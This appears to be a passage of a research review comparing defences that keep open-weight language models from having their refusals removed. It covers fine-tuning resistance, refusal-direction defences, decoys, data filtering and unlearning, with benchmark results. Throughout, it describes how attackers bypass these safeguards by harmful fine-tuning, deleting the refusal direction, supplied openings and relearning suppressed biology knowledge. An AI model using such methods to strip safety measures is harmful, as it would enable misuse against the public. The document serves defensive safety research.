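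TAR's small advantage may not reflect more durable refusals, because a less capable model can get a lower StrongREJECT score without refusing more often.

Another of the five, CRL, builds on circuit breakers by training the model to keep harmful and harmless activations further apart. It reduced average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but the average after malicious attacks was 0.85 with or without it. CRL may therefore help a company adapt a model without accidentally weakening its refusals.

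The researchers also applied seven defences themselves to three eight-billion-parameter models, using the settings each defence's developers recommended. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, four of the defences, including Booster, CRL and SDD, left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's. SDD, like SEAM, aims to make harmful fine-tuning degrade the model. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. The remaining two defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, no better than guessing, yet average harmfulness was still at least 0.70.

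Poor settings could explain some of these failures, so Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster and a version of TAR for each model. They tuned both safeguards against a weakened low-rank attack that lasted at most 64 steps and used 2 percent harmful data. This is closer to the situation Booster's developers designed it for, where a customer of a fine-tuning service hides a few harmful examples among ordinary ones.

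Against that attack, tuning sometimes made a large difference. With Booster, it cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. With TAR, it cut the score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Tuning also usually reduced the loss of general ability. Under the full-strength attack, however, every combination of model and defence scored at least 0.82, with or without tuning. Whether Booster on Qwen3-8B meets the definition therefore depends on the budget and data the attacker is allowed, and anyone with the weights can choose both.

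### When the real attacker trains differently

Li and colleagues published a broader criticism in November 2026. They study model immunization, their term for changing a model before release so that people can't adapt it to a harmful purpose. Immunization methods typically simulate an attacker, and Li and colleagues argue that the resulting protection is fitted to that simulation.

Most of their experiments use image generators, with an artist's style standing in for a harmful capability. They measure protection by how much worse the immunized model learns the style than the original model does:

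$$\text{protection} = 100 \times \frac{S_{\text{original}} - S_{\text{immunized}}}{S_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $S$ is the similarity between the artist's work and the images a model produces after fine-tuning. If the original model reaches 0.80 and the immunized one reaches 0.64, the protection score is 20. A negative score would mean the immunized model learned the style better than the original did.

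Li and colleagues changed one part of the attack at a time. They used different training images and captions, let the attacker take larger training steps, or rescaled the weights before training. The table gives averages over five artists for two immunization methods.

| Attack | IMMA | CLAMP |
|---|---|---|
| As the method's developers tested it | 20.0 | 29.5 |
| Different and altered training data | 6.2 | 15.5 |
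| Larger training steps | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| Rescaled weights | 8.1 | 9.6 |

Rescaling is the most revealing of these changes because it alters the weights without changing the model's behaviour. A model that multiplies its input by two weights, 2 and 3, outputs six times the input, and so does a model with weights of 20 and 0.3. But adding 0.1 to the second weight changes the product from 6 to 6.2 in the first model and from 6 to 8 in the second. Training can therefore follow a different path after rescaling. Protection that disappears after such a change must depend on the particular weight values the developer released, not just on what the model does.

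Defenders might respond by preparing for more kinds of attack. Li and colleagues tried this by immunizing a model with IMMA against five differently worded captions instead of one. When the attacker used a new wording, average protection was 8.8, compared with 9.1 for the ordinary version. Immunizing the model with the attacker's own step size didn't restore the protection either.

The paper's title is stronger than its evidence supports. Li and colleagues tested four existing methods, and some protection often remained after a single change. For one artist, CLAMP still scored 23.8 with larger training steps, down from 37.2. They also report weakened protection in three language models, but only for CLAMP. They did not test TAR, SEAM or Booster.

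Even so, the criticism fits findings on language models. TAR was weaker against low-rank fine-tuning and step sizes unlike those in its simulations. SEAM's main tests raise the same concern, because Wang, Zhu and Wang drew the harmful examples for the defence and the attack from the same collection, though they didn't reuse any. Training against a wider range of attacks might still help. Casper and colleagues suggest researching this, since existing methods each train against only a narrow class of tampering.

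### The case for raising the cost

Many defenders don't claim that a safeguard can last forever. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, and say that practical defences can at best make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome. Tamirisa and colleagues likewise exclude from their threat model attackers who would use a significant fraction of the computing used in pretraining, because such attackers could train an unprotected model of their own.

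Qi, Wei and colleagues compare a limited claim of this kind to the rating of a safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A buyer can use that information even though the safe would eventually open. A rating for a model would similarly have to specify the attacks it covers and the attacker's budget.

A defence's benefit is how much it raises the smallest budget at which some attack succeeds. If an undefended model fails after 10 steps and a defended one after 500, the defence has made the attack 50 times longer. Whether that deters attackers depends on how much each step costs. Casper and colleagues report that developers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples or steps, whereas the best result in outside tests is several hundred steps. They add that even an attack of thousands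 of steps may take just minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data could be a greater obstacle than compute, but nobody has established how much it slows attackers.

Because one person can share a modified copy with everyone else, a defence that discourages most users may still achieve little against deliberate misuse.

The case for these safeguards is stronger when the damage is accidental. Someone who adapts a model for customer service isn't searching for the settings that most weaken its safeguards, so protection against ordinary fine-tuning can help even if a determined attacker could defeat it. Qi, Wei and colleagues count this as real progress, provided that developers say which threat they tested. Tamirisa and colleagues also argue that developers have a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and that releasing a model that criminals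 can easily modify might expose developers to liability.

### What the newest defences were tested against

Two proposals from late 2026 show that researchers still test safeguards against very different attacks. In September, Akram and colleagues combined Booster with Vaccine, an earlier method that disturbs a model's activations during refusal training so that it learns to refuse despite the disturbance. They gave defended versions of Llama-2-7B ten harmful requests before and after fine-tuning them on 500 harmful examples. Every defended version refused all ten requests before the fine-tuning. Afterwards, the version with Booster alone refused five, the one with Vaccine alone refused three, and the one with both refused two.

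The combined method did get the lowest score from an automatic content filter, which Akram and colleagues take as a sign that its replies were less harmful. But they ran each comparison only once, and when they repeated the training and attack with the combined method, it refused four requests instead of two. They also had no undefended model for comparison and did not test an attacker who adapts to the defence. The experiment therefore can't show how much protection any of the three methods adds, as the researchers largely acknowledge.

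In November, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (*Addition by Subtraction*, 2026) tried to make refusals depend on more of the network. They identified the neurons most important for refusal and gradually switched them off during training, so the model had to learn to refuse using others. They tested four models against neuron removal, deletion of the refusal direction and jailbreak prompts, and report large improvements. But they place harmful fine-tuning outside their threat model, so their results don't show whether spreading refusal more widely would slow down fine-tuning that can change every weight.

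TAR and SEAM have the opposite weakness: they are vulnerable to the deletion of refusal directions, because their developers concentrated on fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested this attack on models with each safeguard in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. The attack success rate on one set of requests rose from 2 to 73 percent with SEAM and from 5 to 26 percent with TAR.

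## Safeguards trained to resist removal of the refusal direction

Training a model to withstand fine-tuning gives it little protection against someone who deletes its refusal direction. Kuo and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with and without SEAM or TAR, on three sets of harmful requests. The table shows the attack success rates before and after they deleted the direction.

| Test requests | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
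|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

Deletion avoids both defences because they prepare a model for training on harmful examples, and deleting a direction involves no training.

TAR's advantage in the table is uncertain. The table's figures come from the latest version of the paper, but an appendix to that version gives 68 percent on AdvBench and 77 percent on HarmBench for what appears to be the same attack. In a separate comparison with a different judge, deletion succeeded against TAR on 83 percent of BeaverTails requests instead of 26 percent. When TAR was applied to a one-billion-parameter Gemma model, deletion raised the rate from 5 to 76 percent.

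These rates are all higher than a single edited model would reach, because Kuo and colleagues made 96 edited versions of each eight-billion-parameter model and counted a request as answered if any version answered it. On average, 20 randomly chosen versions achieved about two-thirds of the success of all 96. A single random version of the SEAM model answered only 4 or 5 percent of the requests, although a real attacker would test the versions and keep a good one. A single edit, chosen in advance, changed MMLU scores by at most 1.5 points. Before any attack, TAR itself had lowered the score from 68.0 to 47.4.

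*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at a workshop of the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, found similar weaknesses in three other models: a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had built safety into pretraining, a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard, and Qwen3.5-9B. The study combined malicious system prompts with supplied openings, and separately deleted the refusal direction. Harmful responses rose substantially, and the paper recommends that developers test prompts, activations and weights before release.

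### Training while the direction is deleted

Developers can delete the direction during safety training, so that the model has to learn to refuse without it. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, call their version of this ReFAT. Each harmful request $x$ in the training data comes with a refusal $y$. With probability $p$, the model processes the request with the direction deleted from its activations, which gives the average loss

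$$L = -p\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, \text{direction deleted}) - (1-p)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

A second loss trains the model to keep answering harmless requests. The refusal direction moves as the weights change, so ReFAT recomputes it every few steps.

Yu and colleagues mainly wanted to stop jailbreak prompts. They tested four kinds of jailbreak on three models and found that successful prompts shifted the activations against the refusal direction. When they restored the component along that direction to its usual level, the jailbreaks largely stopped working. This evidence is much broader than that of Arditi and colleagues, who analysed a single suffix, and it suggests that deleting the refusal direction can stand in for many jailbreaks during training.

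ReFAT greatly reduced the success of deletion in all three models, while ordinary refusal training on the same data helped much less.

| Model | Attack success, original | With ordinary refusal training | With ReFAT | MMLU, original and ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% | 65.9, 65.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% | 58.9, 58.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% | 52.0, 52.4 |

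The original Llama model also gave harmful replies to 10.4 percent of requests without an attack, so ReFAT prevented nearly all the extra harmful replies that deleting the refusal direction caused. Under attack, the defended model often began in a friendly tone and then refused the request. Some jailbreak prompts still worked, particularly those that got the model to use Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of harmless requests they used to compute the direction.

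*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepRefusal, which deletes the refusal direction from randomly chosen layers and tokens during training, so the model has to recover its refusal at different points in the network and in the reply. Some training replies also begin with harmful text, and the model learns to stop and refuse.

Deleting the refusal direction succeeded on 92.5 percent of requests with the original Llama-3-8B and 0.2 percent with the defended version. For Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 78.9 percent to zero. Llama-2-7B remained more vulnerable. Attacks using the original model's refusal direction never succeeded against the defended version, but attacks using a direction recomputed on the defended version succeeded 36.9 percent of the time. The training had apparently moved some of the refusal mechanism to a new direction instead of making it independent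 of any one direction. Young cites a similar finding in another seven-billion-parameter model, where adversarial safety training moved refusal to an earlier layer without spreading it over more dimensions.

In tests on Llama-3-8B, Xie and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much less often when training used more deletion. With the probability that controls deletion set to 0.3, attacks succeeded 73.5 percent of the time, compared with 3.3 percent at 0.5. More deletion also made the model refuse more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, with the refusal rate rising from 23.5 percent at 0.3 to 28.5 percent at 0.5 and 49.5 percent at 1. At the chosen setting of 0.5, the model's MMLU score hardly changed, but its conversation score fell from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10 and its mathematics score from 75.4 to 72.4.

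DeepRefusal computes the direction once, before training. When Xie and colleagues recomputed it during training, as ReFAT does, deleting the direction still succeeded 75.8 percent of the time. They found that the recomputed direction was unstable and often no longer controlled refusal. This is hard to reconcile with ReFAT's good results on the same base model, and the two papers don't establish which training details explain the difference.

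The third method is abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART, which Kuo and colleagues proposed after breaking SEAM and TAR. ART finds the layer where deleting the refusal direction would make harmful replies most likely, makes that edit, and then adjusts the original weights so that the edited model becomes worse at producing those replies. On the small Gemma model, ART reduced the success rate of deletion from 93 to 49 percent when used alone, from 80 to 64 percent when added to SEAM, and from 76 to 55 percent when added to TAR. The paper's abstract gives a reduction of 10 to 20 percent, smaller than most of these drops. When used alone, ART also made the Gemma model refuse 11 percent of harmless instructions, up from none.

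Kuo and colleagues then tested both kinds of attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. ART cut the success rate of deletion from 99 to 65 percent but left that of fine-tuning at about 77 percent. When ART was combined with TAR, the rates were 67 percent for deletion and 43 percent for fine-tuning. However, only a tenth of the data in the fine-tuning attack was harmful, and someone with the weights could use much more.

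### Longer refusals

Ordinary refusals are short and similar, which may make them easy to remove. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), Abu Shairah and colleagues fine-tuned models to give a neutral overview of the topic, refuse explicitly, and then explain the ethical reason. The same researchers have also proposed strengthening refusal by adding the refusal direction to the weights.

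Training on extended refusals probably changes what an attacker measures. At the end of a harmful prompt, an ordinary aligned model is about to produce a phrase such as "I cannot", while a model trained on extended refusals is about to begin an overview, much as it would for a harmless question. The difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts may then contain less of what later causes the refusal.

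All three defended models refused every harmful request before the refusal direction was deleted. Afterwards, Llama-2-7B refused 92.7 percent, Qwen2.5-3B 90.9 percent and Qwen2.5-1.5B 96.7 percent. Young reports that refusal in the undefended models fell by 70 to 80 percentage points. Deletion also damaged two of the defended models more than usual. MMLU fell by 4.6 points in Llama-2-7B and 5.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose perplexity nearly doubled. These losses make the edited models less useful to an attacker.

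The experiment tested only the standard deletion attack. An attacker who knew about the defence could compare activations later in the reply, where the refusal begins. The training doesn't obviously prevent this, and a longer refusal may even give the attacker more text to estimate a direction from.

### Hidden and false directions

Other defences try to make the attacker's estimate of the refusal direction wrong. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, describe one by Truong that replaces the activations for refusal with random substitutes, called refusal aliases. It then adjusts the later parts of the network that use these activations so that the model still refuses. Truong tested the aliases against deletion in two models with eight or nine billion parameters.

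*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) leaves the refusal mechanism in place and adds a false signal. It takes over a few neurons that contribute little to the model. When an activation has a large component along the refusal direction, these neurons add an even larger signal at right angles to that direction. The signal grows roughly with the square of the component, so it is strong for harmful requests and weak for most others.

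Suppose harmful and harmless activations differ by $(2, 0)$, where the first coordinate controls refusal. If an early layer adds a decoy of 20 to the second coordinate for harmful requests, the difference becomes $(2, 20)$, about 84 degrees from the true refusal direction. An attacker who deletes the direction $(2, 20)$ throughout the network removes the decoy where it first appears. If a later layer then writes the refusal signal $(2, 0)$ again, the same deletion changes it to about $(1.98, -0.20)$, so nearly all of it survives.

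Once the decoy is gone, however, a fresh comparison would point almost exactly along the refusal direction. A defender can prepare by planting several decoys, but the model can tolerate only so much added signal. If the total squared strength is 100, the defender can plant one decoy of strength 10, four of strength 5, or 25 of strength 2, though each of the 25 would be no stronger than the refusal signal in the example. Muhamed and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total, spreading the strength evenly gives the best guarantee against an attacker who deletes a set number of directions at once.

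On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, decoys cut the success rate of standard deletion from 85 to 1.8 percent, and the rate stayed below 10 percent in all six model families tested. They also worked fairly well against an automated search over weight edits, cutting its success rate from 88.7 to 18 percent. The defence takes about two minutes to run on one processor because it freezes the original weights and trains only the decoys.

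Muhamed and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the defence and keeps estimating new directions after deleting the earlier ones. This attacker succeeded up to 65 percent of the time. Among the defences that require safety training, such as ReFAT and circuit breakers, the best let 58 percent of attacks succeed. Decoys therefore work about as well as training that takes much more compute, but neither reliably stops an attacker who repeats the estimate.

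The test assumes that the attacker has never seen the model without its decoys. This can be true if the developer publishes only the defended version, but not if a hosting platform adds decoys to a model already in circulation, because anyone could measure the refusal direction in the older copy or simply use that copy. Xie and colleagues found that an older copy can also help against a different defence, circuit breakers. On Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers, the attack succeeded 1.2 percent of the time when it deleted the defended model's own refusal direction and 48 percent of the time when it deleted the original model's.

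INSEP tries to remove the difference that the attacker measures. For each layer, it projects the activations onto the refusal direction and computes

$$d = \frac{(m_{\text{harmful}} - m_{\text{harmless}})^2}{v_{\text{harmful}} + v_{\text{harmless}}}$$

where $m$ is the average projection for each kind of request and $v$ is its variance. If the averages are 3 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, $d$ is 4. Moving the averages to 2.2 and 1.8 reduces it to 0.16. Training lowers $d$, with the most easily separated requests chosen at each step, while other parts of the loss preserve the model's refusals and its ordinary answers. Refusal then has to depend on something that a difference between averages doesn't capture.

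### False answers

Decoy hardening is meant to work after an attacker has removed a model's refusals. According to Young, it trains the model so that most of its answers to hazardous requests are then false, which means the attacker can't trust them.

A defence that gives decoy answers would be hard to evaluate with StrongREJECT, because a good decoy could score as high as a real answer. The defence's value depends on how easily the attacker can recognise a decoy. An expert might notice the error or check the reply against a textbook, while a novice might waste time and materials on it. False code is easier to detect because the attacker can run it. The model may also still contain the correct information, which further training could recover.

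### Retests under the same conditions

Most of these defences come from papers that used different models and attacks. Brugere and colleagues, who developed INSEP at J.P. Morgan, retrained it and six other defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used the published default settings and ran five attacks on every defended model. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's average StrongREJECT scores (lower is safer) and the share of replies that directly addressed the request.

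| Defence | One direction deleted | Several directions deleted | Automated search | Supplied opening | Direct replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 98.7% |
| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 98.8% |
| ART | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 96.6% |
| Refusal aliases | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 52.7% |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 99.5% |

ReFAT did much worse here than in its own paper. It barely reduced the effect of deletion and made the model more vulnerable to a supplied opening. This may be because the attacker in this test chose the most effective layer for each model, or because the default settings suit Qwen poorly. When Brugere and colleagues searched for better settings for five of the defences, most improved, by up to 0.32 on an overall score from 0 to 1. The table therefore understates how well some of the defences compared with INSEP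 can work.

Refusal aliases had the lowest harmfulness scores under all three kinds of deletion, but largely because they damaged the model. Nearly half its replies failed to address the request, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 78 to 66 percent. Other defences got low scores in similar ways on other models. For example, a version of Llama-3.2-1B trained to refuse despite disturbances to its activations scored 0.003, but it refused 86 percent of harmless requests.

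INSEP had the best overall score on all eight models when Brugere and colleagues averaged over the attacks, and on seven when they counted only the worst attack. They designed both the defence and the score, so a test by another group would be more convincing. The attacks also estimated the refusal direction from requests much like those in INSEP's training data. INSEP held up when an attacker used unrelated requests, but nobody searched the defended model for a new direction that controls refusal, as Wollschläger and colleagues did with ordinary models.

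None of these methods helped against fine-tuning. After 100 steps of harmful training, an undefended Llama-3.2-1B had a StrongREJECT score of 0.73. With the seven defences, scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.79, and four were higher than the undefended model's. Brugere and colleagues give the lack of difference between defences as a reason to leave fine-tuning out of their main comparison. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, the failure of all seven matters more than their ranking.

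ReFAT and circuit breakers were also among the five defended Llama-3-8B models that failed in the benchmark by Hossain and colleagues. Those models came from the defences' developers, so poor retraining can't explain the failures.

### Attacks that use no refusal direction

Fine-tuning, supplying the opening of the model's response, and the alternative editing method that Young tested on ordinary models do not require an estimate of the refusal direction. Young warns that defences that target the attacker's estimate may be much less effective against that editing method, but none of the experiments described here tested it on a model defended against deletion.

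Decoys and aliases seem the most vulnerable to this method, because they work by corrupting an estimate that it doesn't make. They might still interfere, since the method also compares harmful and harmless requests and could end up mostly targeting the decoy. ReFAT and DeepRefusal train models to keep refusing after a direction is removed. This might help against a broader edit, but that edit could also remove whatever the model had learned to use instead.

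The table summarises the evidence on each defence. "Holds" means that harmful replies stayed rare in the available tests, "fails" means that an attack still produced many of them, and "mixed" means that results differed between models or studies. "Untested" means that no experiment described here covers the case. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence.

| Defence | Deleting one direction | Adaptive attacker | Supplied opening | Fine-tuning |
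|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM | Fails | Untested | Mixed | Fails |
| TAR | Mixed | Fails | Mixed | Fails |
| Circuit breakers | Mixed | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| ReFAT | Mixed | Fails | Fails on one model | Fails |
| DeepRefusal | Holds on most models | Untested | Holds | Untested |
| ART | Mixed | Untested | Mixed | Fails |
| Extended refusal | Holds | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Refusal aliases | Holds, but can damage the model | Untested | No improvement | Fails |
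| Decoy directions | Holds | Fails | Untested | Untested |
| INSEP | Holds | Untested | Holds | Fails |
| Decoy hardening | Allows compliance, but most hazardous answers are false | Untested | Untested | Untested |

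## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Decoys, deeper refusals and the other defences against tampering mostly leave a model's knowledge intact, so an attacker who gets past them can use whatever the model learned in pretraining. A developer can instead try to release a model that never learned the dangerous material, so that removing its refusals would expose little that an attacker could use.

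### Absence compared with refusal

Deleting the refusal direction changes how a model replies but doesn't add facts about viruses. Subtracting the post-training task vector doesn't add them either, because it only moves the model back toward the base model, which also lacks the material if it was left out of pretraining.

This protection depends on whether the developer removed the dangerous documents before pretraining or pretrained on everything and then trained the model to forget. Models made in these two ways might get the same test scores at release. But in the second case, the base model still has the knowledge, and if that base model is public, anyone can use it instead. Even if it isn't, the released model may still hold the knowledge in a form that further training can recover.

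Data filtering removes documents before pretraining, and unlearning trains a finished model to forget dangerous knowledge. A third approach, safety pretraining, teaches refusal and other safe conduct during pretraining. It starts as early as filtering does, but it may leave the dangerous knowledge in place.

### Filtering biology out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and the others on filtered versions of it.

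Their filter had two stages. The first flagged any document containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from research papers relevant to biological weapons. The rest stayed in the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier decided which flagged documents to remove. On a labelled test set, the first stage caught 98 percent of the relevant documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Building and running the full filter took less than 1 percent of the computing used to train a model.

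All the models trained on 550 billion tokens. The "strong" filter did not use the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8.4 percent of the main training data. The "weak" filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens but used the classifier for the last 50 billion, which contained more scientific text. In that last portion, the weak filter removed 5.0 percent of documents and the strong filter removed 9.4 percent.

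The researchers tested dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing, so they first removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer options alone. They also made a version that hid the options and checked which of the four answers the model assigned the highest probability.

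| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Dangerous biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Filtering brought the models down to about the level of guessing when the answer options were hidden, but it removed only about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing when they were shown. General ability hardly changed.

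However, even the unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size, scored 64.6 percent with the answer options shown and 46.3 percent with them hidden. O'Brien and colleagues had stopped training once their unfiltered model passed 50 percent on the original test, and none of their models had the usual training to follow instructions.

### Teaching the filtered models what they had missed

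O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by training them on the collection of papers that the filter was built to exclude, including papers that some of the test questions were based on. They attacked each model four times, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with low-rank fine-tuning. Each attack made two passes through the collection, totaling 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps, and took about 17 hours on two processors.

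O'Brien (2026), the paper's first author, wrote in a summary on the forum LessWrong that scores could rise during the attack but stayed well below the unfiltered model's. The filtered models resisted this training for more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit breakers.

An attack on the activations was more effective only when the models could see the answer options. The researchers suspect that the attack taught the models a general trick for choosing between options.

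The researchers also had another model rewrite the dangerous papers with incorrect details, then mixed the results into the last stage of training. On the multiple-choice test, this made the filtered models slightly slower to learn from the attack, but it often raised their scores on other tests. The false papers may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Ten thousand steps and several hundred

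The figure of 10,000 steps for filtering measures something different from the several hundred that Casper and colleagues give as the best result in outside tests of post-training defences, so the gap between them doesn't show that filtering is far better.

The lower figure is how long defences lasted before other researchers broke them. The higher one is the length of an attack that the filter's own developers ran, which ended before the filtered models had caught up. The attacks also differ because breaking a post-training defence usually means recovering something the model already has, while an attacker facing a filtered model has to teach it new material.

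Steps also vary in size. The attack on the filtered models used 16 passages of text per step, or about 160,000 in total. TAR's developers ran attacks of up to 500 steps with up to 128 passages per step, or at most 64,000 in total. The attack on the filtered models therefore had 20 times as many steps but possibly only 2.5 times as much text. The comparison with circuit breakers is more reliable, because O'Brien and colleagues ran the same attack on both kinds of model.

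They acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much training. Like Casper and colleagues, they think data is more likely to be an obstacle than computing power, because making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

### Why unlearning often turns out to be suppression

A low score after unlearning can mean that the knowledge is gone or that the model has stopped using it. Researchers distinguish the two with relearning tests, which train the model a little further and check whether the knowledge comes back. If it does, it must still have been in the weights, unless the training text contained the missing facts, in which case the model may have learned them again.

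O'Brien and colleagues ran such a test with ordinary encyclopedia text. Models protected by circuit breakers quickly regained their knowledge of dangerous biology, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. Qi, Wei and colleagues had seen a similar recovery in TAR's biosecurity model after training it on biology text that left out the tested information.

These results fit a common account of fine-tuning. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the view that safety fine-tuning adds a "wrapper" that suppresses a model's abilities without removing them. Casper and colleagues report that further training has consistently undone even the best unlearning methods within dozens of steps.

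In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) directly compare filtering and unlearning, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models with up to about one billion parameters after removing the most medical fifth of the training text. They then treated some of the filtered models with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes the activations for medical text towards a random vector.

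Adding RMU to filtering gave little extra protection against fine-tuning, although it made a large difference before any attack. In the largest model, filtering alone raised the loss on correct answers to medical questions by 1.27 compared with an unfiltered model, and filtering with RMU raised it by 4.69. When Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned the models on medical papers, the filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model did, and the version with RMU needed 0.15 million.

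### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi proposed using some of the removed documents to push the model away from the subject while it is still learning everything else. Every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, their method takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting medical text. In its simplest form, this step is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{medical}}(\theta)$$

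where $\eta$ is the usual step size and $c$ sets the strength of the suppression. The plus sign makes the medical loss rise, whereas ordinary training would lower it.

The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers.

| Method | 113M parameters | 224M | 521M | 1,030M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
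| Filtering individual medical words | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

Suppression multiplied the training needed for relearning by about 20 in the largest model, and its advantage grew with model size. It hardly affected the model's predictions of general text, but it did somewhat more damage to biology, the subject closest to the suppressed material among those Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep. Even so, relearning took only 2.09 million tokens, about a hundredth of a percent of the text used in pretraining.

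Filtering alone looks much weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, where 305 million tokens weren't enough to close the gap. The two experiments used different subjects and model sizes, but the main reason is probably that they measured recovery differently. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, which takes far less text than learning to answer questions about obscure facts. The lower figures therefore don't mean that an attacker could restore expert knowledge with 0.10 million tokens.

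### Closing the paths that learning would use

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a related goal, preemptive unlearning, which prepares a model to resist learning something after release, whether or not the model knew it before. Ordinary unlearning removes something a model already knows.

They argue that ordinary unlearning controls a model's present output but not how it would respond to training. Suppose the strength of a forbidden answer is the product of two weights, $a \times b$. If $a = 0$, the model gives no forbidden answer, whether $b$ is 5 or 0.1. But the gradient for $a$ is proportional to $b$. If a training step raises $a$ by $0.1 \times b$, the strength rises from 0 to 2.5 when $b = 5$, but only to 0.001 when $b = 0.1$.

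Gradient sealing tries to make the released model more like the second one. It targets gates, the units in a layer that control how much of a signal passes through. If a gate receives the input $u$, its output in the models they tested is

$$\phi(u) = \frac{u}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

During training, the gradient through the gate is multiplied by the slope of this curve. The slope is 0.5 at $u = 0$, about −0.03 at $u = -5$ and almost zero at $u = -10$. A gate with a strongly negative input therefore passes on very little of the gradient.

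The method first trains a disposable copy of the model on sample data from the forbidden subject and identifies the gates whose inputs rise. It then trains the original model to make those inputs strongly negative, while suppressing forbidden answers and preserving ordinary ones.

In the main tests, the attacker taught the models facts about invented authors, and the defender had prepared using other facts about the same authors. The table shows the highest score for reproducing the forbidden answers, from 0 to 100, counting only the checked points in the attack where the model kept at least 90 percent of its usefulness.

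| Model | No defence | Gradient sealing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.1 | 27.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.8 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.7 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 66.1 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.5 | 98.4 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that sealing usually ranked first or second among the defences they compared. But it gave almost no protection to the largest Qwen model, and the largest Llama model did worse with it than without. The 3B result is also less impressive than it looks, because halfway through the attack the sealed model scored 19.9 for reproducing forbidden answers, about the same as the undefended model's 19.4. The sealed model's worst-case score is low because it leaves out this result, since the model had lost too much of its usefulness by then.

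The seal was also far from complete. In Qwen3.5-2B, it reduced the average slope of the selected gates by about 23 percent on the attacker's data and 11 percent on ordinary text. In a separate test on hazardous biology, a sealed model reached 34.1 percent accuracy after 125 steps of fine-tuning, while the undefended model reached 65.4 percent. But a model with plain RMU reached only 34.8 percent, so the attack was probably too short to distinguish a durable defence from one that merely suppresses the knowledge.

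### Safety pretraining and the limits of filtering conduct

Starting safety training earlier doesn't necessarily make it durable. The safety-pretrained model in *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* remained vulnerable when researchers deleted its refusal direction.

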